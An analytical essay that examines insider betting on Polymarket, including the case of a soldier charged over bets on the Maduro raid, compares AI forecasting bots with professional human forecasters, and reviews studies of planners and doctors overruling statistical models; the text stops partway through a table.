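Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the Army's Special Forces, with using classified information to bet on the operation. The Justice Department alleges in *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* that he was involved in planning the raid from about 8 December, staked about $33,034 on some 13 bets and made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty.

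Nearly all the money went on one contract, which would pay if Maduro lost power by 31 January. The CFTC lists the purchases in its civil case against him:

| Time of purchase (US Eastern) | "Yes" shares bought |
|---|---|
| Evening of 30 December | about 14,600 |
| Evening of 1 January | 73,700 |
| Morning of 2 January | about 90,300 |
| 8:30 to 10 p.m. on 2 January | more than 250,000 |

The bettor paid an average of 7.4 cents a share. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m., and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 to 95.5 cents.

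According to Gokmen (2026), *Trial date set for US soldier in $400K Maduro prediction market case*, Van Dyke's lawyer, Mark Geragos, has argued that only the president could have ordered the operation and that prosecutors will never get him to reveal when and how he did so. Whatever its legal merit, the argument does little to explain away the advantage Van Dyke had from what he knew. At 7.4 cents, the bet was worth making if the raid had even an 8% chance of going ahead and succeeding. Someone who put the chance at 50% would expect to get back $6.76 for every dollar staked.

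His information was not enough to predict how every contract would resolve, because a person can know that a raid is coming and still misjudge whether it will count as an invasion. He also bought "Yes" shares in a contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by 31 January, which eventually resolved to "No". He made money on it only because he sold on the day of the raid.

The purchases barely affected the price. It stayed below 13 cents from the morning of 29 December until at least 1:15 a.m. on the day of the raid, except for a brief jump to about 22 cents at 10:42 p.m. on 2 January. The effect was far smaller than the halfway move in Kyle's model, but Van Dyke staked only about $33,000.

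Other people may also have bet on inside knowledge. A 2026 study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which Nechepurenko (2026) critiques in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, found two other new accounts that made about $142,000 and $75,000 on Maduro's removal. One of them opened at 10:42 p.m. on 2 January, so its first order may have caused the jump. According to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*, prosecutors expect the defence to raise evidence that other military personnel traded on the operation or passed on information about it.

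Reports of unusual trading appeared in the press and on social media soon after the raid. Polymarket identified the bettor and alerted the authorities, according to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită acuzat*. Prosecutors say that on 6 January Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. The securities-law scholar Joshua Mitts, interviewed in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, says that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he used a personal email address. Mitts considers the case an exception because traders can remain completely anonymous.

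On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the indictment (The Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). She left it to the trial to settle whether the contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative that American commodities law covers. The trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, and the CFTC's civil case is on hold until the criminal case ends.

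### The engineer and the search rankings

In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a Google engineer with using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets concerned Year in Search, the rankings of popular searches that Google publishes every December. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir had already drawn attention to a trader who made over $1 million by predicting those rankings with "uncanny precision".

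If the allegation is true, the engineer's bet was even safer than the soldier's. A president can call off a raid at the last minute, but an employee who has seen Google's compiled ranking risks little beyond a late revision or a dispute over the contract's wording. On a share bought at 10 cents, he could expect to make almost 90 cents.

However, a run of accurate bets does not prove that a trader had inside information. A trader with no connection to Google might have made the same bets by being unusually good at analysing public search data. Prosecutors need evidence beyond the trading record of what the engineer saw at work.

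Employers can act without a criminal conviction, and Mitts thinks company rules on trading will do more than anything else to deal with the problem. OpenAI dismissed an employee over prediction-market trading in February 2026.

### Counting the insiders

Mitts and his co-author Moran Ofir tried to measure informed trading across the whole of Polymarket from February 2024 to February 2026. They examined each pairing of an account (or "wallet") with a market in which it had bet, and scored it on five signals:

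- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profitability
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how far the trader bet in one direction

They flagged 210,718 pairs. These had a win rate of 69.9%, and Mitts and Ofir estimate their "anomalous profit" at $143 million.

The third signal is a problem, because a screen that favours profitable bets will find winners even if nobody knows anything. Suppose 100,000 people each buy one share at 40 cents and exactly 40% of them win. Together they break even. Now suppose a screen flags 35% of the winners but only 10% of the losers:

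| | All bets | Flagged bets | Profit on flagged bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 40,000 | 14,000 | $8,400 |
| Lost | 60,000 | 6,000 | −$2,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | $6,000 |

The flagged bets win 70% of the time and make a healthy profit without any inside information. The example shows that the 69.9% figure is weak evidence on its own, but not that it is an illusion, because the real screen may depend less heavily on profit than this one. A win rate also means little without the price, since people who pay 70 cents a share should win 70% of the time.

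Mitts and Ofir tested whether chance could explain the win rate by shuffling the data many times, a method called a permutation test. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the random ones. How much this rules out depends on how they shuffled the data. If they shuffled the outcomes and reran the entire screen each time, the random win rates would contain the same selection bias, and the remaining gap would be good evidence that some traders knew more than the price reflected. If they kept the same flagged bets and shuffled only the outcomes, the test would only confirm that bets chosen partly for winning had won unusually often. They don't specify which method they used in their published summary.

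The 60 standard deviations are also less impressive than they sound. If the 210,718 bets were independent, one standard deviation of the win rate would be only about 0.11 percentage points, so 60 would be less than 7 points. But the bets are not independent, because many accounts can win on the same event.

Even a perfect version of the test would rule out only luck, not skill. Mitts says he would also count traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election as informed. Their edge came largely from reasoning about data that others could have collected, so the $143 million includes gains from better reasoning as well as from better information. Mitts and Ofir call it "almost certainly a lower bound" because the screen ignores sales, positions below $500 and insiders who keep their bets small. But any lucky or skilful outsiders the screen flags raise the estimate,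 so the true figure could be lower.

Some individual cases are more convincing than the total. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on a strike by that date. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000.

### Skill or inside knowledge

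Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for traders who do better than luck would explain among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they kept the events, sizes, prices and times of its bets, but randomly chose whether it had bought or sold in each event. They did this 10,000 times to simulate the profits the account could have made by chance. If its actual profit was in the top 5% of these simulated profits, they called the account a skilled winner.

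About 3.14% of accounts qualified. Their orders predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute most price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices, to these accounts.

About 5% of accounts that bet at random on enough events would pass, so the 3.14% is not by itself evidence of skill. The researchers found better evidence when they identified skilled accounts from one set of events and tested them on another. Of those accounts, 44% passed again, compared with roughly 10% of mutual-fund managers.

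The method cannot show whether these traders are clever or have inside knowledge. As Nechepurenko points out, a basketball bettor who reads injury news quickly and an official who repeatedly trades on secrets would both look skilled. He promotes a competing way of detecting leaks, but his objection doesn't depend on it. The test also misses anyone who trades on a single secret, because it needs at least ten events to work reliably. Gómez-Cram and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies the three Maduro accounts as lucky.

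They therefore used a separate rule to look for one-time insiders. It flags accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and then stopped. The 1,950 flagged accounts made an average profit of about $15,000, or $29 million in total. One made $409,882, which matches the profit in the Van Dyke indictment to within a dollar. But this rule also selects for winning, so it would catch a newcomer who made one lucky bet during a crisis and never returned.

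### Long shots on military action

*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, avoids this form of selection by defining long shots without using anything that happened after the bet. A long shot is a purchase of at least $2,500 within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of long shots should win.

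| Type of market | Long shots that won |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Political | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

The military figure is hard to attribute to selection and is what we would expect if some bettors knew about operations in advance, but there are other explanations. Traders may have underestimated the chance of military action during an unusually violent period, as they underestimated Trump's chances in 2024. The bets also cluster around a few events. Before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, for example, eight accounts placed winning long shots across three closely related contracts and together made $1.8 million. If a handful of strikes decided most of the bets, the 52% figure rests on far fewer independent outcomes than bets. Some winners may also have been outsiders copying suspicious trades, which anyone can see on the public ledger.

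The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also found that winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in most of the final twelve hours before military markets closed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a contract on whether a strike will happen by some date closes early only if the strike happens. Every "Yes" bet in the hours before an early close therefore wins.

### Do insiders improve the price?

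Defenders of insider betting draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets pool knowledge scattered among many people. If the public is supposed to learn from a price how likely a war is, excluding the people who know most seems perverse. Mitts notes that traders could be said to provide for free the forecasts that businesses would otherwise pay consultants for.

The objection is that insiders' winnings come from uninformed traders, as they do with shares. Mitts argues that ordinary customers will leave a platform if it becomes known for insider trading. The market would then have less money to attract informed traders, including the honest analysts who improve its prices.

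Other traders lose more to informed traders here than in the stock market. If we accept the $143 million and divide it by the $54.4 billion wagered on Polymarket between January 2021 and March 2026, informed traders took about $26 for every $10,000 wagered. The comparable estimate for company insiders' purchases was 10 cents. There is little sign so far that this has driven people away. Daily active users more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, although the number might have grown faster without the scandals.

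The evidence that insiders make prices more accurate is also thin. The orders of the 1,950 suspected insiders predicted outcomes, but their trading volume did not significantly reduce errors in the price. Qin and Yang found that markets with more one-sided trading, a common sign of informed traders, produced worse forecasts. They also found better forecasts in markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and attribute this to well-informed specialists in niche subjects. Both findings are correlations, and one-sided trading could equally come from a crowd betting on the wrong outcome. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to measure what fraction of each price movement happened before the news became public, but could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets.

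The public learned very little from the suspected insider trading in the Maduro case. Three hours before the announcement, the price still implied less than a 13% chance that he would lose power that month, and a forecaster with only public information, whether human or AI, had little reason to think it was badly wrong. But a more accurate price would have risked revealing a military secret. If the bets had pushed the price to 80 cents on the evening of 2 January, Maduro could have seen the warning on Polymarket's website.

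## AI forecasters against professional human forecasters

The suspected insiders on Polymarket probably had information that other traders lacked. In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems predict the same kinds of events, but as far as anyone knows, neither has private information. The results therefore give an idea of how people compare with AI systems when they have no insider's advantage.

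### How FutureEval compares the two sides

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run contests between professional forecasters and bots since 2024. It now calls the series FutureEval. A typical bot is a program that searches the news, gets several forecasts from a large language model and combines them. Metaculus has chosen the professionals, or Pros, for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

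In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros were not asked, because selecting on the shared questions would have picked some bots that were just lucky on them. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

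The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7), or −15.4. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.3), or +28.8, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 30%. If 70% is the right probability, the bots lose about 2 points on average for being 10 percentage points too low.

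Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the spring contest, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added the latest season on 1 December:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
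| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The Pros were ahead every time, but their lead almost disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a change far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the summer result does not show equality

The Pros' summer lead of 0.26 points has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equal, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. Data from a small or noisy contest can be compatible with both equality and a substantial gap.

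The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6.3 points either way, so the Pros could be 6.6 points better, a third of their lead in mid-2025, or the bots could be about 6 points better. To show that the teams are practically equal, Metaculus would have to choose a gap too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If that gap were one point and scores varied as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions, even if the true difference were zero. The apparent improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

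The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against the Pros. In an individual ranking, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Every question has to resolve within a few months, so FutureEval cannot measure how well either side forecasts over several years.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete as individuals. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 5 September an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

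A win like this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, which suggests that luck matters a lot. The entrants also may not be the world's best human forecasters. The scoring rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for longest, so a bot that checks every question daily has an advantage over a person whose job leaves less time for it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and might be expected to give them more weight.

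### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, makes the most direct claim that AI forecasters match the best human ones. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench scores AI systems on a changing set of questions, some built from data series such as temperatures or share prices and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.2², or 0.04.

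Earlier in the year the superforecasters still had a clear lead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives their Brier score on market questions as roughly 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objections to the July claim deserve an answer.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Superforecasters pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that each adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. ForecastBench may therefore show that AI has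 caught up with individual superforecasters under unfavourable conditions, but not with a team of them. FutureEval avoids both problems by giving current Pros the same questions as the bots and letting the Pros talk to one another, and the results there were also close.

Another objection is that an AI can do well by copying the market. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market price for a question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A bot that copies the market benefits from any information insiders have already added to the price, without having any information of its own. Its forecasts are useful, but its score reveals little about its own reasoning.

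*Not So Fast* also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, while relying heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of better judgement. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, so establishing a small edge this way would take many years.

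### Where people still have an edge

Some of the bots' remaining errors come from information they cannot reach. De Neufville says that they struggle with some web pages that people can read, particularly pages that use JavaScript. If an election authority publishes results on a page that a bot cannot read, anyone who opens it can tell whether the bot's forecast is too high or too low. That person has an information edge even though the page is public. The edge will probably disappear once the bot has a better browser.

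Other errors come from reasoning. De Neufville describes bots that misapply probability, are too confident in an argument or miss a connection that another forecaster would make. Bots have also done badly on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute believe that AI still trails the top superforecasters on these questions, but they have not finished a new test.

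Judgement is harder to classify. People learn from experience how committees stall and how politicians back down, and much of this knowledge is never recorded. It looks like better reasoning but may come from more observation, as with the long-serving employees whose share trades did so well. De Neufville now thinks such judgement matters less than he once thought. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but a bot can do that analysis.

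Success in fantasy football depends on both judgement and information. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap but elite humans still hold the edge* (2026) compared chatbot-run teams with human ones in a contest based on English football. After eight rounds the chatbots averaged 499 points, close to the average person's 502 but about 75 behind the top 1,000 people. A former champion thinks the models are worst at predicting how many minutes a player will play. That depends on injuries and managers' choices, which a person who follows a club closely may know more about. However, if Reuters picked the top 1,000 by their scores this season, part of their lead is luck.

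### What the bots have seen and people have not

AI forecasters can also have better information than people. Mantic, a British start-up, gives its AI specialised datasets that are behind paywalls. When its bot beats a person who has not seen the data, we can't tell whether it reasoned better. Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in public PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, which hardly any of its human opponents would have read. In FutureEval, Pros have three days to forecast each question and bots submit in the last hour and a half, so the bots may see news that a Pro who answered on the first day has missed.

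Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others used 1.00, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the project. This is consistent with the idea that information matters, but it is only a correlation, and careful developers may also do many other things better. Expensive data is evidently not essential, since Liang beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

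People can also use AI to research questions more thoroughly. Top forecasters already use it for research, so a human win over an AI forecaster may be partly due to AI.

### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that these events contain a lot of unavoidable randomness, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, however intelligent, and that people already perform close to that limit.

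The bot team went from 20 points behind the Pros to about level in a year, and this trend is usually cited as evidence that AI will overtake them. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass the Pros by mid-2027. But we would expect bots to catch up with the Pros whether there is a ceiling at the Pros' level or AI is about to go past it. Results from the next two summers should be much more informative than those from the last one.

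People may not have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. Someone who tested only the ordinary forecasters might have mistaken their performance for the limit.

The limit on how well someone can forecast also depends on what they have observed. Whether American forces would capture Maduro was highly uncertain to the public, but much less so to a soldier who helped plan the raid. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that nobody can reason much better than a good team of people with the same evidence, bots could still forecast better than people by collecting more of it.

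### Why parity is not efficiency

Bots would be epistemically efficient relative to the Pros if the Pros could not predict the direction of the bots' errors. Equal accuracy rules out this efficiency unless the bots and the Pros always make the same forecasts.

Write b for the bots' probability and h for the Pros', and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

((b − x)² + (h − x)²) / 2 = ((b + h) / 2 − x)² + (b − h)² / 4

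The left side is the average of the two teams' Brier scores. The first term on the right is the Brier score of a forecast halfway between theirs. So if the teams are equally accurate over many questions, the halfway forecast scores better than either team, by a quarter of the average squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 80%, and it happens. The two scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but a forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

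A Pro who could see the bots' forecast could therefore partly predict its error. When the Pros' forecast is higher, the bots' forecast is on average too low, and the best simple correction is to move it halfway to the Pros' forecast. The bots could correct the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

The Pros' forecasts would be of no use in correcting the bots' only if the bots' Brier score were better by the full average squared difference between the two teams' forecasts. If the teams typically differ by 10 percentage points, the bots would need a lead of 0.01. Metaculus already has both teams' forecasts on every shared question, so it could check how far the bots are from this standard. The check would not show whether the Pros' contribution came from information or from reasoning.

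### The missing experiment

None of these contests gives forecasters real private information, so they can't measure what insiders like those on Polymarket might add to a good AI forecast. An experiment could measure this if organisations supplied figures that they planned to publish within a few weeks. Researchers would show each figure to a random half of the Pros and give the other half an equally long document with nothing useful in it, in case extra reading alone made people more careful. All the Pros would see the bots' forecast and say whether it was too high or too low.

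The researchers would then give the same figure to a copy of the bot. The improvement in its forecast would measure the information edge. Any advantage informed Pros still had over the informed copy would come from reasoning or from other things they knew.

The effect should be easy to detect. On a question where public information leaves the probability at 50%, a signal that is right 90% of the time is worth about 37 points on Metaculus's scale, nearly twice the Pros' largest lead over the bots. A few dozen questions would be enough to detect an edge of that size. It would take more questions to measure how quickly the edge shrinks when the bot can search for traces of the secret, as the agent in the share example did with the broker's orders.

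## Sales planners and doctors who overrule a model

Unlike the forecasters in those contests, sales planners and doctors often have private information when they see a model's prediction. A planner may have heard that a large customer is about to cancel an order, and a doctor has talked to the patient. Both can usually overrule the model, and researchers can later check whether they were right to.

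Most of the models in these studies are old and simple. Some extrapolate past sales, and one adds up points for a few facts about a patient. The results are a poor guide to how people compare with the AI systems of 2026, but a much better guide to what people do with information that a model lacks.

### Local knowledge and the broken leg

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central authority could plan an economy. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples of people with such knowledge include a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and someone who knows that a machine is standing idle. He thought almost everyone has some advantage of this kind over everyone else.

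Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach the authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. This argument is weaker now that a retailer can keep separate records for every product in every shop and language models can read free text. But somebody still has to notice the idle machine and record it before the opportunity passes.

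Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* contains the standard example of a fact that a model lacks. A formula gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

People find too many exceptions to a model's predictions. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about cinema visits and gets 100 wrong. A friend knows of ten evenings on which a broken leg makes the formula's prediction wrong. If she overrules it only on those evenings, its errors fall to 90. But suppose she also overrules it on 40 other evenings because of hunches that contain no information. The formula is right about 90% of the time on those evenings, so she corrects about 4 errors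 and introduces about 36, which raises the total to about 122. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks.

The friend had information that the formula lacked and used it correctly on the ten evenings when it mattered, but she misjudged where else the formula was wrong. A planner can make the opposite mistake. He might correctly pick out the one product whose forecast is too low because of a coming promotion, then raise the forecast by three times as much as needed. Evidence that people have extra information therefore doesn't show that they use it well, and evidence of either doesn't show that they can tell when the model is wrong.

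### What planners' adjustments did to forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes collected from four companies. In each company, software forecast demand and planners then adjusted the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain.

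Planners adjusted forecasts routinely, not only in exceptional cases. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food company adjusted 91%. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told the researchers that people at such meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on, then accept later ones unchanged when they get tired.

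Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information about a coming event, because managers will notice if such a change goes wrong. This is plausible, but Fildes and Goodwin could not check directly whether a change came from talking to a customer or just from looking at a graph, because none of the four companies kept an effective record of the reasons for adjustments.

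Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction. Random guesses would have been wrong half the time if the software's forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high, so the planners could predict the direction of the software's errors to some extent, but not reliably. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

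The retailer's planners looked much worse, because their upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 without believing that 550 was likelier. We can't conclude that people misused their information unless we know they were predicting the same quantity as the model.

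### Why percentage errors flatter downward adjustments

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, average percentage error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. This probably exaggerates how bad the upward adjustments were. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) shows that percentage errors treat the two directions differently, because the calculation divides each error by actual sales.

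Suppose the software forecasts 100 units. In the table, a planner either raises the forecast to 150 or lowers it to 50, and sales turn out to be either 200 or 50.

| Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Change in percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 100 units (50%) | 50 units (25%) | 25 points better |
| 150 | 50 | 50 units (100%) | 100 units (200%) | 100 points worse |
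| 50 | 50 | 50 units (100%) | 0 units (0%) | 100 points better |
| 50 | 200 | 100 units (50%) | 150 units (75%) | 25 points worse |

Every adjustment in the table changes the error by 50 units. But good upward adjustments usually go with high sales, which make the improvement look small, and bad ones go with low sales, which make the damage look large. For downward adjustments it is the other way round.

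Davydenko and colleagues examined 7,544 monthly forecasts for 413 products at another company, which made everyday consumer goods. Upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 31% to 41%. The researchers then divided each product's average error in units after adjustment by the software's average error for that product, and averaged these ratios. On this measure, upward adjustments reduced the error by 4% and downward ones by 29%, so the planners still handled bad news much better than good news. Optimism remains a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, because the count of adjustments in the wrong direction at the other companies doesn't depend on how error is measured.

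### Merchants who could overrule a stocking tool

A more accurate forecast does not necessarily mean more profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, a randomised trial at a car-parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that made stocking decisions from data, and the trial tested the effect of letting merchants override it. The merchants were corporate buyers responsible for stock, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

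The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new product has little sales history, while a merchant may have heard about demand for it from garages or suppliers. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the tool already has most of the relevant evidence, and the merchant can add mainly hunches.

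If so, the merchants had useful information about some products but could not tell which ones, so the company could allow overrides only for growing products. It would need a new trial to confirm that this works, because a pattern that researchers find by splitting one experiment's results into subgroups may not hold in the next experiment.

Merchants can also adjust an algorithm's inputs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later large field experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could override the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Their adjustments increased profitability by 4.92% on average compared with the fully automated system.

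A merchant is more likely to have private information about demand than about the best number of units to order, which also depends on things like delivery times and storage costs. If she changes only the forecast, the algorithm still calculates the order. This would explain why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain, but the two may also have differed in their tools, products and staff. To test the explanation, an experiment would have to randomly assign merchants at one company to change either the forecast or the final order.

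### Meeting the model halfway

People also make mistakes when they combine what they know with a model's advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong studied people who predicted demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information it lacked. They found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weight every time. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

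Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units in each of two weeks. In the first week, the planner has no information that the model lacks, but she has a feeling that sales will be 120. In the second week, she knows that a customer who always buys 40 units has cancelled, so she expects 60. If she always goes halfway between the model's forecast and her own, her final forecasts are 110 and 80. She should have stayed at 100 in the first week and gone to 60 in the second. A fixed weight gives her opinion too much influence when she has no extra information and too little when she has a lot.

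Averaging worked well for the bots and the professional forecasters on Metaculus because nobody could say which team was better informed about a given question. But the planner knows when a customer has phoned her with a fact the model lacks. She can do better than averaging by starting with the model's forecast and adjusting it only for the effect of that fact, which here gives 100 − 40 = 60.

To do this, she has to know what information the model has already used. If the customer cancelled last week through the company's website, the model may already include the cancellation, and subtracting 40 would count it twice. This may be why "feature transparency", showing people what information the algorithm uses, reduced the bias in the experiments by Balakrishnan and her co-authors. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) also cites this result.

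### A test for information outside the data

An expert can have valuable private information and still predict much worse than a model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome Y that is the sum of two independent quantities and some noise:

Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm sees only X and predicts X. An expert sees both X and U, but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive or negative:

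expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Suppose X and U are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and there is no noise. The algorithm's average squared error is 1. The expert's is about 85, because she predicts −2, 0 or 2 for an outcome that is often above 10 or below −10. But anyone who has both predictions can subtract sign(X) from the expert's and recover sign(U). Adding 0.8 × sign(U) to the algorithm's prediction reduces its average squared error from 1 to about 0.36, so the expert's prediction can greatly improve the algorithm's even though it is very inaccurate by itself.

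Comparing accuracy would miss this. Alur and colleagues test instead whether experts' predictions contain any information about the outcome beyond what is in the recorded features. Their procedure for doctors is as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions about these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again. Repeat this many times with new tosses.
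4. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

If the doctors' decisions depended only on the recorded features and random variation, swapping decisions between patients with the same recorded features should make no difference on average. If the swapped decisions almost always do worse, the doctors knew something about the patients that the data did not record.

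The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which dates from 2000 and adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

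| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients who needed admission and got it | Other patients sent home |
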